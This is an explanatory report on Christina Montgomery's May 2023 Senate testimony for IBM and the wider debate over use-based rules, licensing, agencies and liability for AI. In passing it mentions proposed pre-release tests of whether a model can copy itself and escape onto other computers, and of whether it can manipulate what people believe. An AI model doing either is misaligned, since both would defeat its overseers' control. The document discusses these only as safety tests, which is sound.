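# Christina Montgomery's Senate testimony on AI regulation, 16 May 2023

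## The hearing and what IBM proposed

On 16 May 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. She asked for what IBM calls precision regulation, which means regulating specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier. Marcus had founded AI companies and was well known as a critic of systems like ChatGPT. Montgomery's proposal did not include a new federal agency for AI or a licensing scheme. Both men favoured such an agency, and Altman wanted it to require companies to get a licence, which it could revoke, before building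 or releasing the most capable models.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the lead member from the minority party. Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him but was made with voice-cloning software, using words written by ChatGPT. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he calls the session the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. The subcommittee later held *Principles for Regulation* on 25 July and *Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* on 12 September. Several senators said that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat that mistake with AI.

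Montgomery is a lawyer who spent some thirty years at IBM before General Motors hired her (Bloomberg Law, *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits*, 2025). At the time of the hearing she ran IBM's global privacy programme and sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. She also led IBM's internal AI Ethics Board, which oversees how the company builds and sells AI. Blumenthal introduced her as the board's chair, though she described herself in writing as co-chair. IBM sells to businesses, not consumers, as she told the senators more than once. It builds AI models and also helps other firms use them, so how a law divides duties between those two activities directly affects its business.

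Montgomery gave the Senate her views in several forms, which do not match exactly. She submitted a written statement, read out a shorter one, and answered questions alongside the other witnesses for nearly three hours. Senators Durbin and Blumenthal then sent her further questions, which she answered in writing on 5 June (Montgomery, 2023).

### The wrench

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) argued for precision regulation by comparing AI to a wrench. A wrench can help to assemble a desk or build an airplane, and the law treats desks and airplanes very differently, but not primarily because of the wrench. She argued that Congress should therefore write rules for specific uses of AI, such as chatbots, loan decisions and police investigations.

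Montgomery left the wrench comparison out of her spoken statement but kept its conclusion, that AI is "just a tool". When Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked her to explain IBM's position, she said regulation belongs at the point of risk, where the technology meets society.

The comparison suits software sold for a single job, such as scoring loan applications. It less obviously suits a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which people can put to many different uses, because one such model may be much more dangerous than another, while wrenches are all about equally harmless. The word "primarily" also allows for some rules on the tool itself, and one of Montgomery's own requests is for such a rule.

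### The four elements

Montgomery divided the proposal into four elements. One, which she called "different rules for different risks", would make the law stricter for uses of AI that can do more harm. She contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants or drafts an email with a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. The chatbot would face very few rules and the decision-support system demanding ones, even if both used the same model.

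That only works if companies know in advance how their uses of AI will be classified, so her next element was a clear definition of risk. Government would give guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, meaning that they can seriously harm people. Both the developer, the company that builds a model, and the deployer, the company that puts it to use with customers or the public, could then tell which requirements applied. She suggested that both the size and the likelihood of a possible harm should count. She did not supply a list, though she named credit and law enforcement as uses of particular concern in her written statement and added elections and misinformation at the hearing. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed all three witnesses for two or three specific reforms, she answered that "we need to define the highest-risk uses of AI", which left the hardest part, the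 definition itself, to Congress.

Transparency, the third element, contains two duties that fall on different companies. In practice, the deployer, which runs the chatbot or hiring tool, should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human instead. The developer should disclose technical information about how it built the model and how well the model performs, as well as the data it used for training. Montgomery offered IBM's AI Factsheets as an example, comparing them to nutrition labels. She did not say how detailed the disclosure should be, or whether it should go to the public, customers or a regulator.

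The developer's duty also departs from Montgomery's wrench analogy, in which rules depend mainly on how a tool is used. A company trains a model before most of its uses exist, so a rule on disclosing training data regulates the tool itself. The rule is mild, and Montgomery left it out when she summarised the proposal's four elements aloud, but she returned to it in her reply to Kennedy.

Finally, companies would have to carry out impact assessments for higher-risk uses. An impact assessment is a documented test of how a system may affect people, including tests for bias. The company would then formally declare that it had done the work. Deployers of high-risk systems would have to keep monitoring and re-testing them. The written statement does not provide for anyone outside the company to check the results. Altman, answering Kennedy's question a few minutes after Montgomery, asked for independent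 audits by experts who belonged to neither the company nor the agency.

### What IBM had asked for in 2020

Durbin told the witnesses that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Montgomery replied, correctly, that this was nothing new for IBM. In January 2020 the company had published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who directed its policy lab from Washington and Brussels. IBM released the proposals a day before its chief executive led a panel on AI in Davos during the World Economic Forum. *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) described the aim as a set of rules stricter than industry might write for itself and looser than governments might impose on their own. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said that if companies refused or waited,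 governments would react to some event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". He also thought complying with standards might help lower companies' legal liability.

Hagemann and Leclerc built their scheme on three pillars. Accountability should be proportionate to the risk of the application and to the company's role in it. There should be transparency about where a system is in use, how, and why it reaches its conclusions. And companies should validate fairness and security by testing for bias before deployment and again during use. From these pillars they drew five duties for companies:

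1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official.
2. Assess every system's potential for harm, and assess the higher-risk ones in depth.
3. Disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses.
4. Be able to explain any decision or recommendation with significant consequences for a person.
5. Test for bias, before and after release.

Much of this survived into 2023, though the differences are considerable. Montgomery kept the phrase "different rules for different risks", the slogan "don't hide your AI", and the proposal to test and re-test for bias. She also cited IBM's precision regulation policy in a footnote, so her silence on a point from 2020 does not necessarily mean that IBM had dropped it.

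The largest difference between IBM's 2020 proposal and Montgomery's testimony is who decides what is risky. In 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc proposed that each company judge the risk of its own system by looking at the intended use, the degree of automation and how heavily people would rely on the output. By 2023, Montgomery wanted a common definition that would bind everyone. She also wanted Congress to require developers to disclose information about their training data. Hagemann and Leclerc had asked companies to keep audit trails for such data, and had stressed that companies need not disclose source code or trade secrets.

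The four elements also leave out the duty to explain individual decisions, although Montgomery mentioned explainability to Kennedy. She did not repeat the earlier suggestion that companies could test for bias properly by following agreed standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". The 2020 paper had proposed liability safe harbors, meaning partial protection from legal claims, as a reward for companies that certified to such standards. Her testimony did not propose a safe harbor, and she wrote that those responsible for harm should answer for it.

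On one point, IBM proposed less in 2023 than it had in 2020. Under the 2020 version, companies would have had to document their assessment of a high-risk use in detail, keep the records for a minimum period and open them to audit. The 2023 version included only the assessment and the company's declaration that it had taken place.

The names for the companies also changed. Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished "providers", who contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, from "owners", who train, manage, operate or own the models in commercial use. Montgomery wrote of developers and deployers, terms that divide the roles differently. In 2020, Hagemann and Leclerc assigned training to the owner, which made sense when a bank might train its own credit model. But a bank that builds a service on another company's general-purpose model has not trained that model, and the developer that did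 may never learn what the bank does with it.

### Ethics boards and facial recognition

Montgomery wanted companies to share the burden with Congress. She wrote that any company active in AI should appoint a lead AI ethics official responsible for its strategy and set up an ethics board, or something like it, to guide the work. IBM had done both. Appointing the ethics official had been the first of the five duties in 2020. In 2023 she moved it to a separate passage on the role of business, where she wrote that companies "must have (or be required to have)" such arrangements. The parenthesis leaves it unclear whether she was asking for a law or for voluntary action. She omitted it from her spoken testimony and called on other companies to follow IBM.

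Montgomery cited facial recognition as evidence that an ethics board can change what a company sells. In June 2020, soon after the killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He added that IBM opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called IBM's withdrawal the boldest step yet by a large technology firm against discriminatory use of the technology. Montgomery said the AI Ethics Board was central to the decision.

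On 28 June 2023, six weeks after Montgomery testified, IBM's British subsidiary signed a contract with the UK Home Office for a platform that matches fingerprints and faces. The Home Office (2023) listed five stages of work in its award notice. The third adds a face-matching algorithm for immigration records, and the last adds facial matching for law enforcement. In a correction, the Home Office (2023) put the contract's value at £54.7 million before tax.

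Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and The Verge, contrasted this contract with the 2020 pledge. The platform compares a photograph with a database of stored images, a method known as one-to-many matching. In September 2020 IBM itself had described this method as the kind of facial recognition most likely to serve mass surveillance and racial profiling. Imtiaz Mufti, a spokesman for IBM, denied any conflict. He said the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and the British platform helped police and immigration officers identify suspects. It could not take in video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would typically need. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International answered that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law.

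Whether IBM kept its promise depends largely on the meaning of "general purpose", and Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* pointed out that IBM had never specifically defined the term. A matching system for one government department is arguably not a general-purpose product, so IBM may have kept to the letter of its promise. The contract is harder to reconcile with the company's own warning about one-to-many matching. In the reply that Wilding printed, Mufti did not say whether the AI Ethics Board had reviewed the work, so it is difficult to judge how much the board constrains IBM's sales. Precision regulation would not necessarily forbid such a system. Montgomery had named law enforcement as a high-risk use and asked for bias testing and continual monitoring there.

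### The six-month pause

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause would restrict the technology itself regardless of its use, which is hard to reconcile with precision regulation. Montgomery rejected the idea in her written statement, saying that no pause was needed because "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions".

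She was milder at the hearing than in writing. Late in the hearing, Hawley asked each witness about the letter. Montgomery said the time would be better spent on ethics and responsible technology than on a pause in development. When Hawley asked whether a pause would help people work out safety standards, she replied that she was "not sure how practical it is to pause", but that safety protocols should certainly have priority. She did not repeat to Hawley her written claim that the systems were under control. Doubting that a pause is practical is a different objection, since a pause can be impractical and still be needed.

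Altman thought the letter framed the problem wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, and had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six. He thought the important thing was whether a model passed audits and safety tests, not the number of months that passed. But he expected that developers would one day encounter something they did not understand and would have to stop.

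Marcus had signed the letter. He told Hawley that it sought a moratorium only on systems like GPT-5, not on all AI development, but he declined to defend that narrower pause either, saying he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment instead, so that no company would release a system to something like 100 million people without outside review and a good case that it was safe. Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was going to pause. Marcus agreed, and explained that he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were.

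## Who would enforce the rules: a licensing agency, existing regulators or the courts

Montgomery's written statement lists duties for companies but does not name anyone to enforce them. Altman and Marcus both wanted a new federal agency, so several senators asked Montgomery whether IBM wanted one too. Her answers shifted during the morning. Hawley doubted that an agency would work and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Montgomery's comments on lawsuits at the hearing conflict with what she wrote three weeks later.

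### The agencies Altman and Marcus had in mind

The agency Altman proposed would license only models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the broad abilities of a person, and not for what the models of 2023 could do.

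Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, although the figure would have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on particular abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people do or believe. The manipulation test is hard to reconcile with what he told Hirono, because it might well cover models that he thought needed no licence. He had already told Hawley that he was nervous about the power of such models to persuade voters in the next year's election.

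Marcus modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Before releasing a system on a very large scale, a company would have to persuade outside scientists that its benefits outweigh its harms. An agency would monitor the system after release and could order its recall. Marcus told Durbin that existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with some of the problems, but he thought the risks were so numerous and required so much expertise that a Cabinet-level organisation was probably needed. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) adds that small releases for research should need little more than registration.

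Altman proposed licensing models according to what they can do, while Marcus proposed safety reviews that would depend mostly on how many people will use a model. A weak chatbot with 100 million users would therefore need a review but no licence. A very capable model that a company kept for its own use would need a licence but might not need a review.

The FDA comparison has had a mixed reception. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) studied what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a licence based partly or wholly on them. They found several reasons to think that simply copying this system would work poorly for the most advanced AI models.

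### Montgomery's answers on an agency

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, was the first to ask Montgomery about an agency for AI. He had just pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Altman and Marcus had agreed that AI needed an agency too. Montgomery said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. She acknowledged that no existing agency regulates the technology itself, but when Graham asked whether there should be one, she said "I don't think so".

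Graham then asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," Montgomery said, and began to explain that government must first define the risks. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Graham interrupts her repeatedly, and she never says which tools she means. Her answer fits precision regulation if she meant tools for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but it concedes much of Altman's case if she meant powerful general-purpose models. She tried to return to defining risks, which suggests she meant high-risk uses, but that is weak evidence for attributing a policy to IBM.

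Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, questioned Montgomery next. He asked about the European Union's approach, but she brought up the agency again. She did not want to delay rules for present risks, and said that existing regulators had made clear they could act in their own fields. Coons objected that those regulators lack resources and many of the legal powers they need, and Montgomery agreed on both points. Her preferred approach would therefore also need Congress to give existing regulators more money and, in some cases, more authority.

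Booker said that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she replied. He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right kind of agency, in addition to using current law. Montgomery said Congress should make sure it understood the technology and had the skills and resources to regulate its uses. She ended with "So, yes", although nothing else in that answer required a new agency.

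Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who planned to reintroduce a bill for a digital commission, spoke right after Booker. He said twice that two of the three witnesses wanted an agency, so he evidently still counted Montgomery as opposed, and she did not correct him. When he asked about the dangers of creating one, Altman worried that it could slow American industry, and Marcus worried that large companies could capture it. Montgomery named the risk of failing to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing, and said they had to be held accountable "agency or no agency".

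Taken together, her answers were more open to an agency than the flat refusal Graham heard. In her view, existing regulators should start at once, with better resources, and Congress could add a specialised body later, as long as it regulated uses of AI. She was willing to accept such a body but did not ask for one.

Her written answers mostly fit that reading. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked for enforcement by "relevant regulatory agencies with technical expertise". She also wanted a way to find gaps where no existing regulator has the power to remedy harms to consumers. She did not propose a new agency or licences, and did not say who should find the gaps or fill them.

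IBM has kept to this approach. In May 2026 Krishna told Fox Business, in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, that banking regulators had never treated AI as a different technology and were always going to regulate how banks used it. Banking is a favourable example because banks already have powerful regulators. Misinformation, which Montgomery also considered high-risk, is much harder to assign to one regulator, and she told Coons that issues such as elections span several domains.

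### The case against licensing

IBM soon took a firmer position on licences than "some of them, potentially, yes". Business Insider India (2023) reported that Krishna, speaking around the time of the B20 business summit in India in August 2023, said he did not think "pausing or licensing AI altogether" would be effective. That autumn he made his case more fully in an article addressed to Congress and the administration. A slightly different version appeared in Inquirer Business on 10 October as *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023).

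Krishna argued that licensing would raise costs and slow innovation, especially for smaller companies and for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and adapt. He argued that it would therefore strengthen the few companies already in the lead. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He cited computer chips as a precedent, writing that the United States has never licensed the invention of new chips and instead regulates when, where and how people use them. The precedent is imperfect, because since October 2022 the United States had required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it identified those chips by their performance.

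Other large companies disagreed with IBM. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Microsoft supported a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Its president, Brad Smith, called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk cases, according to Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* (2023).

At the hearing, Marcus and Hawley shared Krishna's concern about regulatory capture but not his conclusion. Marcus told Welch that rules could look tough while mainly keeping out small companies that could not afford to comply, but he still wanted an agency. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they supervise, so he preferred to rely on the courts. His objection also applies to IBM's proposal to use existing regulators, since they are agencies too.

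Blumenthal said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. Coons had made nearly the same complaint about the existing regulators that Montgomery wanted to rely on. Underfunding is therefore a problem for both plans, but a new agency would also have to recruit its staff and write its procedures from scratch.

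Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Under his proposal, smaller companies and open-source projects would still have to follow some rules, because a small model can also do great harm, but they would not need a licence below the threshold. Krishna does not address this exemption in his article. If it held, much of his argument about costs would fail.

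It might not hold for long. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, pointed out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Training an image-recognition system to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of mid-2023, would cost less than $1 million to train. Its developers had used 384 specialised chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. That would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they quote, $1.44 an hour, and about $2.3 million at the highest, $4.10, though bulk buyers usually pay less.

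Falling costs put Altman's two aims in conflict. If the licensing threshold stays at a fixed level of ability, it will eventually cover the small developers he wanted to exempt. If the agency raises the threshold to keep exempting them, models that once needed a licence will no longer need one.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that anyone could enforce a licence. Malicious developers could ignore it, and governments would have to monitor data centres ever more closely, with unprecedented international cooperation. They thought licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most. They treated this as a reason to reject licensing, but the delay could be valuable if researchers used it to find better safeguards.

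Their other main objection is that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. Thousands of products built on one model would share its security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might face the same software at every other employer. A licence requirement could be unenforceable and still shut out competitors if law-abiding companies obeyed it and malicious ones did not.

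*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), supports Montgomery's position on the agency. Licensing would need a dedicated body and clear standards, which could take years to set up, and a single AI "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. But the brief also raises problems for IBM's position, because many of the same difficulties apply to the disclosure rules Montgomery favoured. It warns that even "fairness" has no self-evident definition that regulators could apply. Its recommendations include outside audits under government oversight and a system for reporting harmful incidents to government, neither of which was part of precision regulation as Montgomery described it.

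Some critics thought Altman's licence would do too little. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls licensing especially inadequate if it covers only models above a certain scale of capability. Licensing also raises legal difficulties, particularly if an agency can revoke the licence. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give models some protection but does not rule out regulating them. The government would, however, have to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models, because the constitutional right to fair procedure depends on having such an interest.

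Montgomery herself later rejected licensing when she looked back on the hearing in a training video she presented, IBM's *How responsible AI can prepare you for regulations* (2024). In the transcript, which YouTube Library published as *Congressional Testimony on AI Ethics*, she says that a licensing regime would be "a serious blow to open innovation", the phrase Krishna had used. She added that technologists would find ways around detailed rules on the technology before the ink was dry. She was describing a system that controls who may build AI, which is broader than licensing certain tools, but she no longer mentioned any tools that might need a licence.

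### Letting people sue

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted Congress to create a federal private right of action, which would let people harmed by AI sue companies individually or in class actions. Plaintiffs could include someone who had received false medical information from a chatbot.

Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI, but he welcomed clearer laws. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out, but he warned that they can take a decade or more and that existing law was not designed for harms such as a foreign government producing billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was a powerful tool, and asked how IBM would like to face a suit for $100 billion.

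He offered Montgomery the last word, but before she could answer, Blumenthal said that she had suggested a duty of care, "which I think fits the idea of a private right ...". Montgomery replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." She added that AI "is not a shield" and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible for it, whether or not it relied on software.

The duty of care came from an older debate. Earlier in the hearing, Montgomery had told Graham that IBM wanted liability to depend on a "reasonable care standard", and she connected this with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In July 2019 IBM had proposed making these services legally responsible for taking reasonable care when they moderate content (Carrier Management, 2019). That would weaken a protection internet companies already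 have, but it would not necessarily let individuals sue AI developers, because Congress can impose a duty of care and leave a regulator to enforce it. However, Blumenthal had explicitly linked the duty to a private right of action, and Montgomery agreed without qualification.

On 5 June she took a different position in her written answers to Durbin:

| Question | At the hearing, 16 May | In writing, 5 June |
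|---|---|---|
| Private right of action | "Yes, that's exactly right", when Blumenthal linked it to a duty of care | Opposed; regulators should enforce the rules instead |
| New liability framework for AI | No direct answer; companies that discriminate using AI are already responsible | Unnecessary; existing common law can handle most cases |
| Section 230 | IBM supports a reasonable care standard | Congress should not extend its protection to AI |
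| Preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law | She did not raise it | In favour, where state laws address similar concerns |

Only the answers on a private right of action conflict directly. Montgomery did not refer in writing to her exchange with Blumenthal or explain the difference.

Montgomery opposed a private right of action, but she thought common law would resolve most disputes about AI. Common law is the body of rules that judges have developed case by case, and it already lets people sue over negligence, for example. She allowed that a few situations might require reconsidering who should be liable. She also suggested that a national privacy law could hold companies accountable for AI systems that make important decisions about people.

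Marcus gave the opposite answer to Durbin's question. He wrote that liability law did not anticipate systems that can cause harm on a large scale and whose workings are largely hidden. He wanted Congress to require licences and watermarks for every generative AI system in public use, so that victims could trace harm to its source. He also wanted companies to be liable for some indirect harms, such as when other people use their tools to mass-produce misinformation. His disagreement with Montgomery is largely about proof. A rejected loan applicant knows which bank to sue, but may be unable to show that the bank's software was at fault, or whether the bank or the software's developer caused the problem.

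Krishna's public statements that autumn were closer to Montgomery's tone at the hearing. He wrote that AI companies should be "accountable, not immune to liability" and called Section 230 "a cautionary tale". In an interview with POLITICO, *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he said developers should answer for flaws in their systems and deployers for harmful uses. He acknowledged that such rules would expose IBM to legal risk, but said companies whose models are open to the public would face more, because IBM mainly builds models for businesses that have their own reasons to obey the law. He did not say how lawmakers should enforce this accountability or whether injured people should have a new right to sue.

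Federal preemption could block some of the lawsuits that Montgomery expected to settle most questions of liability. Much of American common law is state law, and a federal statute can displace it along with the laws that state legislatures pass. Montgomery asked for preemption of "state laws addressing similar concerns" and did not say whether that included common-law claims. If it did, a person harmed by AI could lose the right to sue under state law without gaining a federal one. IBM has continued to favor a single national rule. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna called for federal legislation and regretted that Congress had failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws.

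## Whether rules on use can cover a general-purpose model

Mazie Hirono raised the hardest objection to precision regulation about halfway through the hearing. She told Montgomery that the same AI tool can write a joke or generate "something that is like an election fraud kind of a situation", and that she did not see how a rule on use would separate the two. She thought Congress would have to do "a heck of a lot more" than look at what people use AI for. Her time was running out, and Blumenthal called the next senator before Montgomery could answer.

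Unlike a credit-scoring program, a chatbot built on a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose that a regulator can classify in advance. The user decides the purpose and can change it with every message.

### The reply Montgomery might have given

Montgomery came closest to replying a few minutes later, when Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked which other kinds of AI policymakers should keep in mind. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she said that generative systems, which produce text or images, raise new problems of misleading content that "absolutely need to be studied". But she also said that AI had existed for a long time and could do much else, so she still wanted to regulate it "where it's touching people and society".

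In her written statement, Montgomery more bluntly called it "a serious error" to respond to generative AI by regulating the technology apart from its application, as some people wanted. She said this would arbitrarily hinder innovation, and argued that rules tied to risk would cover any application, including unforeseen ones.

In support she cited *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, an IBM white paper she had written with Francesca Rossi, the company's global leader on AI ethics, and Joshua New of its policy lab. This account calls foundation models "general-purpose models". The three summarised their position in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. They accepted that these models can create new risks and worsen old ones, and gave the example of hallucination, when a model produces plausible falsehoods. Even so, they wanted the law to stay "risk-based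 and technology neutral" and to focus on deployers. They asked policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models, and study emerging risks carefully.

These points can be combined into an answer to Hirono. Congress can regulate what people do with the tool without deciding whether the tool itself is safe. It needs no rule for jokes, but it can forbid deceiving voters and punish whoever does it, because the deception does the same harm with a chatbot as with a printed leaflet.

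Rules on use work better for punishment than for prevention. Someone planning election fraud will not conduct an impact assessment first. The company running the chatbot could, but it would be required to only if its chatbot counted as a high-risk use. If the company's stated purpose determines the risk level, a chatbot offered for general help is exempt. If every possible use counts, almost any such chatbot is high-risk, including the one that recommends restaurants, Montgomery's own example of AI that needs few rules.

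A list of high-risk uses also prevents little harm unless it is complete. Booker doubted that anyone could write a complete list, telling Montgomery, "We don't know all of them."

### One chatbot with three uses

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the hearing that she and her staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. It directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address Klobuchar called completely fake. Unlike Hirono's example, this one doesn't require a fraudster, since an honest voter could ask the same question.

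Suppose a bank (the deployer) builds a chatbot on another company's general-purpose model (that company is the developer). Customers ask it where to eat, loan officers ask it to help assess applications, and one customer asks where to vote. These three requests would face very different requirements under Montgomery's four elements.

For the restaurant recommendation, the bank would have to do little more than tell the customer that they are talking to an AI system and whether a human is available. The developer would still have to disclose how it built the model, how well the model performs and what data went into it, because Montgomery's written statement does not limit that duty to high-risk uses.

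The loan application would trigger nearly all the other requirements. The bank would have to carry out an impact assessment, test for bias, attest that it had done so, and keep re-testing the system. For example, it could compare the chatbot's advice on applicants who have similar finances but are of different races. If the bank found a gap, it might be unable to explain or fix it because it did not train the model. The developer's disclosures might help, but none of the four elements would require the developer to fix the problem.

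The duties would not prevent the bank's AI from giving a customer the wrong polling place. Montgomery named elections as a high-risk area, but the bank did not build an election tool, and its tests for bias in lending would not include questions about voting. Telling the customer that they are talking to AI would not correct the address. The developer's performance figures might show that the model often invents facts, but nobody would have a duty to stop it from answering. The bank would still be responsible afterwards for a fault in someone else's model, since Montgomery told Welch that companies must answer for AI they deploy "that disseminates misinformation on things like elections".

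Congress could close this gap by requiring public chatbots to send voting questions to election officials. Such a rule on use would fit precision regulation, but someone has to think of each rule beforehand. Blumenthal had already mentioned wrong answers about drug interactions, which would need a separate rule.

Altman answered Klobuchar by citing his own company's controls. He said OpenAI's model refuses some requests and the company monitors use, so it can detect someone producing many such tweets even if a single one is acceptable. Those controls might catch an organised campaign but would probably miss one voter asking an honest question.

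### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

Montgomery described the developer's duty to disclose in two ways. In writing, she applied it to AI developers in general, which makes it a rule on models. When Coons asked about elections, she said that any algorithm used in that context should come with disclosure about its data and performance. This narrower version fits precision regulation better. But for a general-purpose model, the two versions would have nearly the same effect. A developer with thousands of business customers has to assume that at least one of them works on elections or credit, so it would have to prepare the disclosures under either version.

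IBM's emphasis on deployers could also benefit it commercially. In November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, IBM published *Precision Regulation for Data-Driven Business Models*, which urged policymakers to examine how different consumer-facing businesses create different risks. Duties on companies that deal with the public would fall heavily on OpenAI, which develops its models and offers them to consumers through ChatGPT. They would also fall on IBM's customers, such as banks. IBM would have lighter duties whenever it only supplied the model, and it could sell those customers help with compliance. Montgomery told Hawley that IBM had been "out ahead" in developing technology for documenting training data and monitoring models.

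A small lender would be in the weakest position because it would have to test a model it did not build and might lack the staff to test it well.

None of this makes IBM wrong about deployers. The bank knows what the decision is and who is applying, and it can put a human in charge. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a Stanford policy brief, independently supports part of IBM's case. It concludes that some interventions work better at choke points downstream of the model. In Klobuchar's example, that might be the social network where the false tweet spreads. The brief also concludes that liability for downstream harm would disproportionately hurt developers of open models. Those developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and have little control over it afterwards.

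In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing the work more evenly, with each organisation taking on the risk assessments for which it has substantially more information or ability than others in the chain. They listed nine minimum practices for developers, including setting limits on acceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse such as automated disinformation, and having testers attack the model to expose its weaknesses. They tried the guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, though only retrospectively and from public information. They wanted such standards to be mandatory, with regulators strong enough to enforce them.

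Under that division, the bank would test its lending, and the developer would test how often the model invents facts about subjects such as voting. This seems to suit the bank's chatbot better than Montgomery's split, because each company would look for the faults it can find.

### The case for rules on models

Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability or only the harmful act. "I think both," Altman said. He believed in "defense in depth", with limits on both what a deployed model can do and what it does. A safeguard inside the model has the advantage of working before anyone has chosen a use. Altman had told Hirono, for instance, that GPT-4 refuses requests for violent content or encouragement to self-harm.

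Markus Anderljung and colleagues made a fuller argument two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They gave three reasons why regulators should not wait for a harmful use of the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, so a developer may discover them only after release. Once a model is available, preventing misuse is hard. Its abilities can also spread quickly, for example when a developer publishes the model or someone steals it. They proposed safety standards and powers to enforce them, possibly including licences. Registration and reporting would let regulators see what developers are doing. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model and monitor it afterwards. The proposal covered only models that might severely endanger public safety, so Montgomery's rules could still apply to everything else.

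Rules on models do not fully answer Hirono either. Marcus told her that developers cannot yet build an AI system that recognizes everything that counts as harm. Instead, they collect examples of harmful requests, and the system checks whether new requests resemble them. But a dishonest campaign leaflet may look very much like an honest one, and a model that can write one can write the other. Designing a new biological agent, one of the thresholds Altman suggested to Ossoff, is different because very few people have a legitimate need to do it. Rules on models work best when the ability itself is dangerous, while Montgomery's approach works better when the setting makes an ordinary ability harmful, as in lending.

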